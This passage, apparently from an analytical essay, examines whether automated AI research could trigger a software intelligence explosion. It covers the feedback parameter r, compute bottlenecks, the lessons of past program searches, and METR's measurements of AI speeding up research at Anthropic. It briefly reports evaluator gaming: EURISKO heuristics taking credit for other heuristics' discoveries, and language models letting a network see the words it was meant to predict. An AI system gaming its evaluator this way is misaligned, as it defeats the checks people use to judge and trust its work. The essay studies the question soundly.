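If a is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 2 this factor is about 0.71, so if the first doubling takes a month, the next three take about 21, 15 and 11 days. At r = 1 every doubling takes a month. At r = 0.5 the factor is 2, so the next three doublings take two, four and eight months.

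Software progress could be dramatic for a while even if it eventually fizzles out. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adds other quantities to the model, including the initial speedup from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the loss from having many researchers work in parallel.

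Researchers can estimate r today, while people still do most of the research, by counting how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done in a field doubles. The research group Epoch has done this for several fields, using the number of researchers as a measure of effort. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for solving logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. The estimate for image recognition is probably the most relevant to modern AI, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4.

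Eth and Davidson raise these figures to between 1 and 4, because the figures leave out improvements made after training and gains in capability that don't show up as efficiency. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware was also growing when the historical gains were made. Under their assumptions, they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60%. A more confident forecast would be hard to justify, because the range extends well to both sides of 1.

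### Can past searches tell us r?

The projects in this history don't provide a direct estimate of r. Researchers typically report how good a program was before and after a search, which gives the number of doublings. The 11% that Karpathy's agent saved was about 0.17 of a doubling, and the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training was about 0.015. But r also depends on how much the search added to all the earlier research on the same code, and nobody kept track of that.

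Koza's count of human-competitive results comes closest to the data the model needs, with around 0.3 doublings of results per doubling of computing power. Putting 0.3 into the model would still be a mistake, because the model relates software quality to the total research ever done, while Koza's figure relates a count of circuits and controllers to the speed of computers in a given year.

The model rests on a more basic assumption, that improved software does the next round of research, but few of these searches worked that way. Lion, an optimizer found by evolutionary search, does not make that search any better at finding optimizers. AlphaEvolve did help to train the Gemini models that write its edits, but it cut their training time by only 1%, which does very little to speed up further improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine came closest to a real loop, but it could only change the code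 around a fixed language model.

The searches are more informative about a, the benefit of extra effort. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than people do, because copies of one system can easily share what they know. But copies may have the same ideas. When Si and colleagues trained a language model to propose better research ideas, it increasingly repeated a few simple ones. On Kaggle competitions, ScienceFlow's repeated attempts mostly succeeded and failed on the same problems. If a million AI researchers have less varied ideas than a million people would, both a and r will be smaller than the historical data suggest.

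### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out what this could do to r. It uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, a common way to combine two inputs, and gives compute about two thirds of the weight:

research = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

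With compute fixed, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The exponent of 1/3 divides r by three, so an explosion would need a historical r above 3. The post uses growth figures for AI laboratories to estimate an adjusted r below 1.

Eth and Davidson reply that if better software halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so the effective supply of compute grows. They also point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But they concede that their argument holds only if small experiments stay informative. If researchers can learn something useful only from models near the frontier, and the frontier keeps moving, each experiment will still use about as much compute as before.

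The history of program search provides a lot of evidence on this disagreement, and most of it supports the bottleneck. Predicting how one method will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting which of two methods will be better there, and a search for new methods requires the second kind of prediction. Many of the Lion searches overfitted their small proxy task, the advantage of the best new optimizers shrank as models grew, and most proposed changes to the transformer did not carry over to new settings. An AI system with plenty of time to think might design better experiments, which might reduce this problem. So far, though, the reliable way to compare two methods at scale has been to train large models with both.

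Some improvements can be tested without large experiments. AlphaEvolve could time a kernel without training anything, but that kernel accounted for only a small part of Gemini's training time. The larger potential gains are in architectures and training methods, which need large experiments to test.

Training time is a separate obstacle, because the largest models take months to train, which would delay each round of improvement even if the ideas came instantly. Eth and Davidson think this would slow an explosion without preventing it, as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the total stays under 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months, however many runs there are. Some of the efficiency gains would have to go toward shortening training instead of improving models.

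Existing data probably can't determine r, because compute and the number of researchers have grown together. The forum post therefore proposes experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing their progress. A large AI company could run one, and the result would be more informative than another reanalysis of old trends.

### Does blind search predict what agents can do?

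Forecasting from past cases requires deciding which ones are similar enough. AutoML-Zero and a modern coding agent both generate programs and test them, but they have little else in common. AutoML-Zero changed instructions at random, without regard to what they did. An agent can read a paper, work out why an experiment failed, write a better test and simplify the resulting code, all of which people had to do for AutoML-Zero and Lion.

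The old searches had a low yield largely because they relied on random mutation, so they are a poor guide to how many good ideas an agent will have. A forecaster who concluded in 2020 that automated design needed thousands of processors and days of computing to produce useful results would have badly underestimated the agents that now win Kaggle medals.

Past program searches are a better guide to what happens when an evaluator is wrong or incomplete, because agents depend on evaluators too. EURISKO's heuristics took credit for other heuristics' discoveries, and forty years later language models found ways to let a network see the next word it was supposed to predict. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". Yang argues that the loop may stop after one pass if an AI system cannot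 tell whether its latest change was an improvement. He added that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

### Measuring automated research directly

AI companies now publish figures on how they use their own systems, and these figures are better evidence than any analogy. Schlak reports that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80% of their code, but have to check it line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher safely and argues that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading laboratories.

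Outside tests also show fast progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take human testers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original tests. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

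Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that AI does much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can score them, and that real work is much messier. By his analysis, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Five months is a short period, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. But the gap he describes fits the record of program search, where results on a convenient test were usually better than results on the task people cared about.

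Neither kind of measurement shows how much faster AI is improving as a result. Kwa tried to use Anthropic's published figures to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's researchers, and the discussion of his estimate shows why the amount of code written is a poor substitute. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every result needs both coding and other work, making coding instant can at most double the number of results. When the amount of code rises by much more than that, AI must also be speeding up the other work, or much of the extra code must be of little use. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

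METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data trying to measure the speedup. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi adds that a naive extrapolation would bring full recursive self-improvement in less than a year.

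METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is substantially speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic withheld that analysis too.

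A doubling in speed also isn't enough to infer r, because progress would speed up whenever AI added a lot of research effort, even if r were 0.5. The difference between a high and a low r would appear later, when progress either kept accelerating or slowed again, and it would be hard to see while Anthropic was also adding hardware. An extrapolation like Zvi's assumes an answer to whether progress would keep accelerating, which the feedback model leaves open.

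Much may depend on the parts of research that nobody can score automatically, some of which METR included in its latest tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

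Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why coding and mathematics have improved much faster than judgment. The failure at designing evaluations is more relevant here, because a system that improved itself without human help would have to write its own evaluator. People have written the evaluator for nearly every successful program search, from the Traveller simulator to AlphaEvolve's kernel timings.
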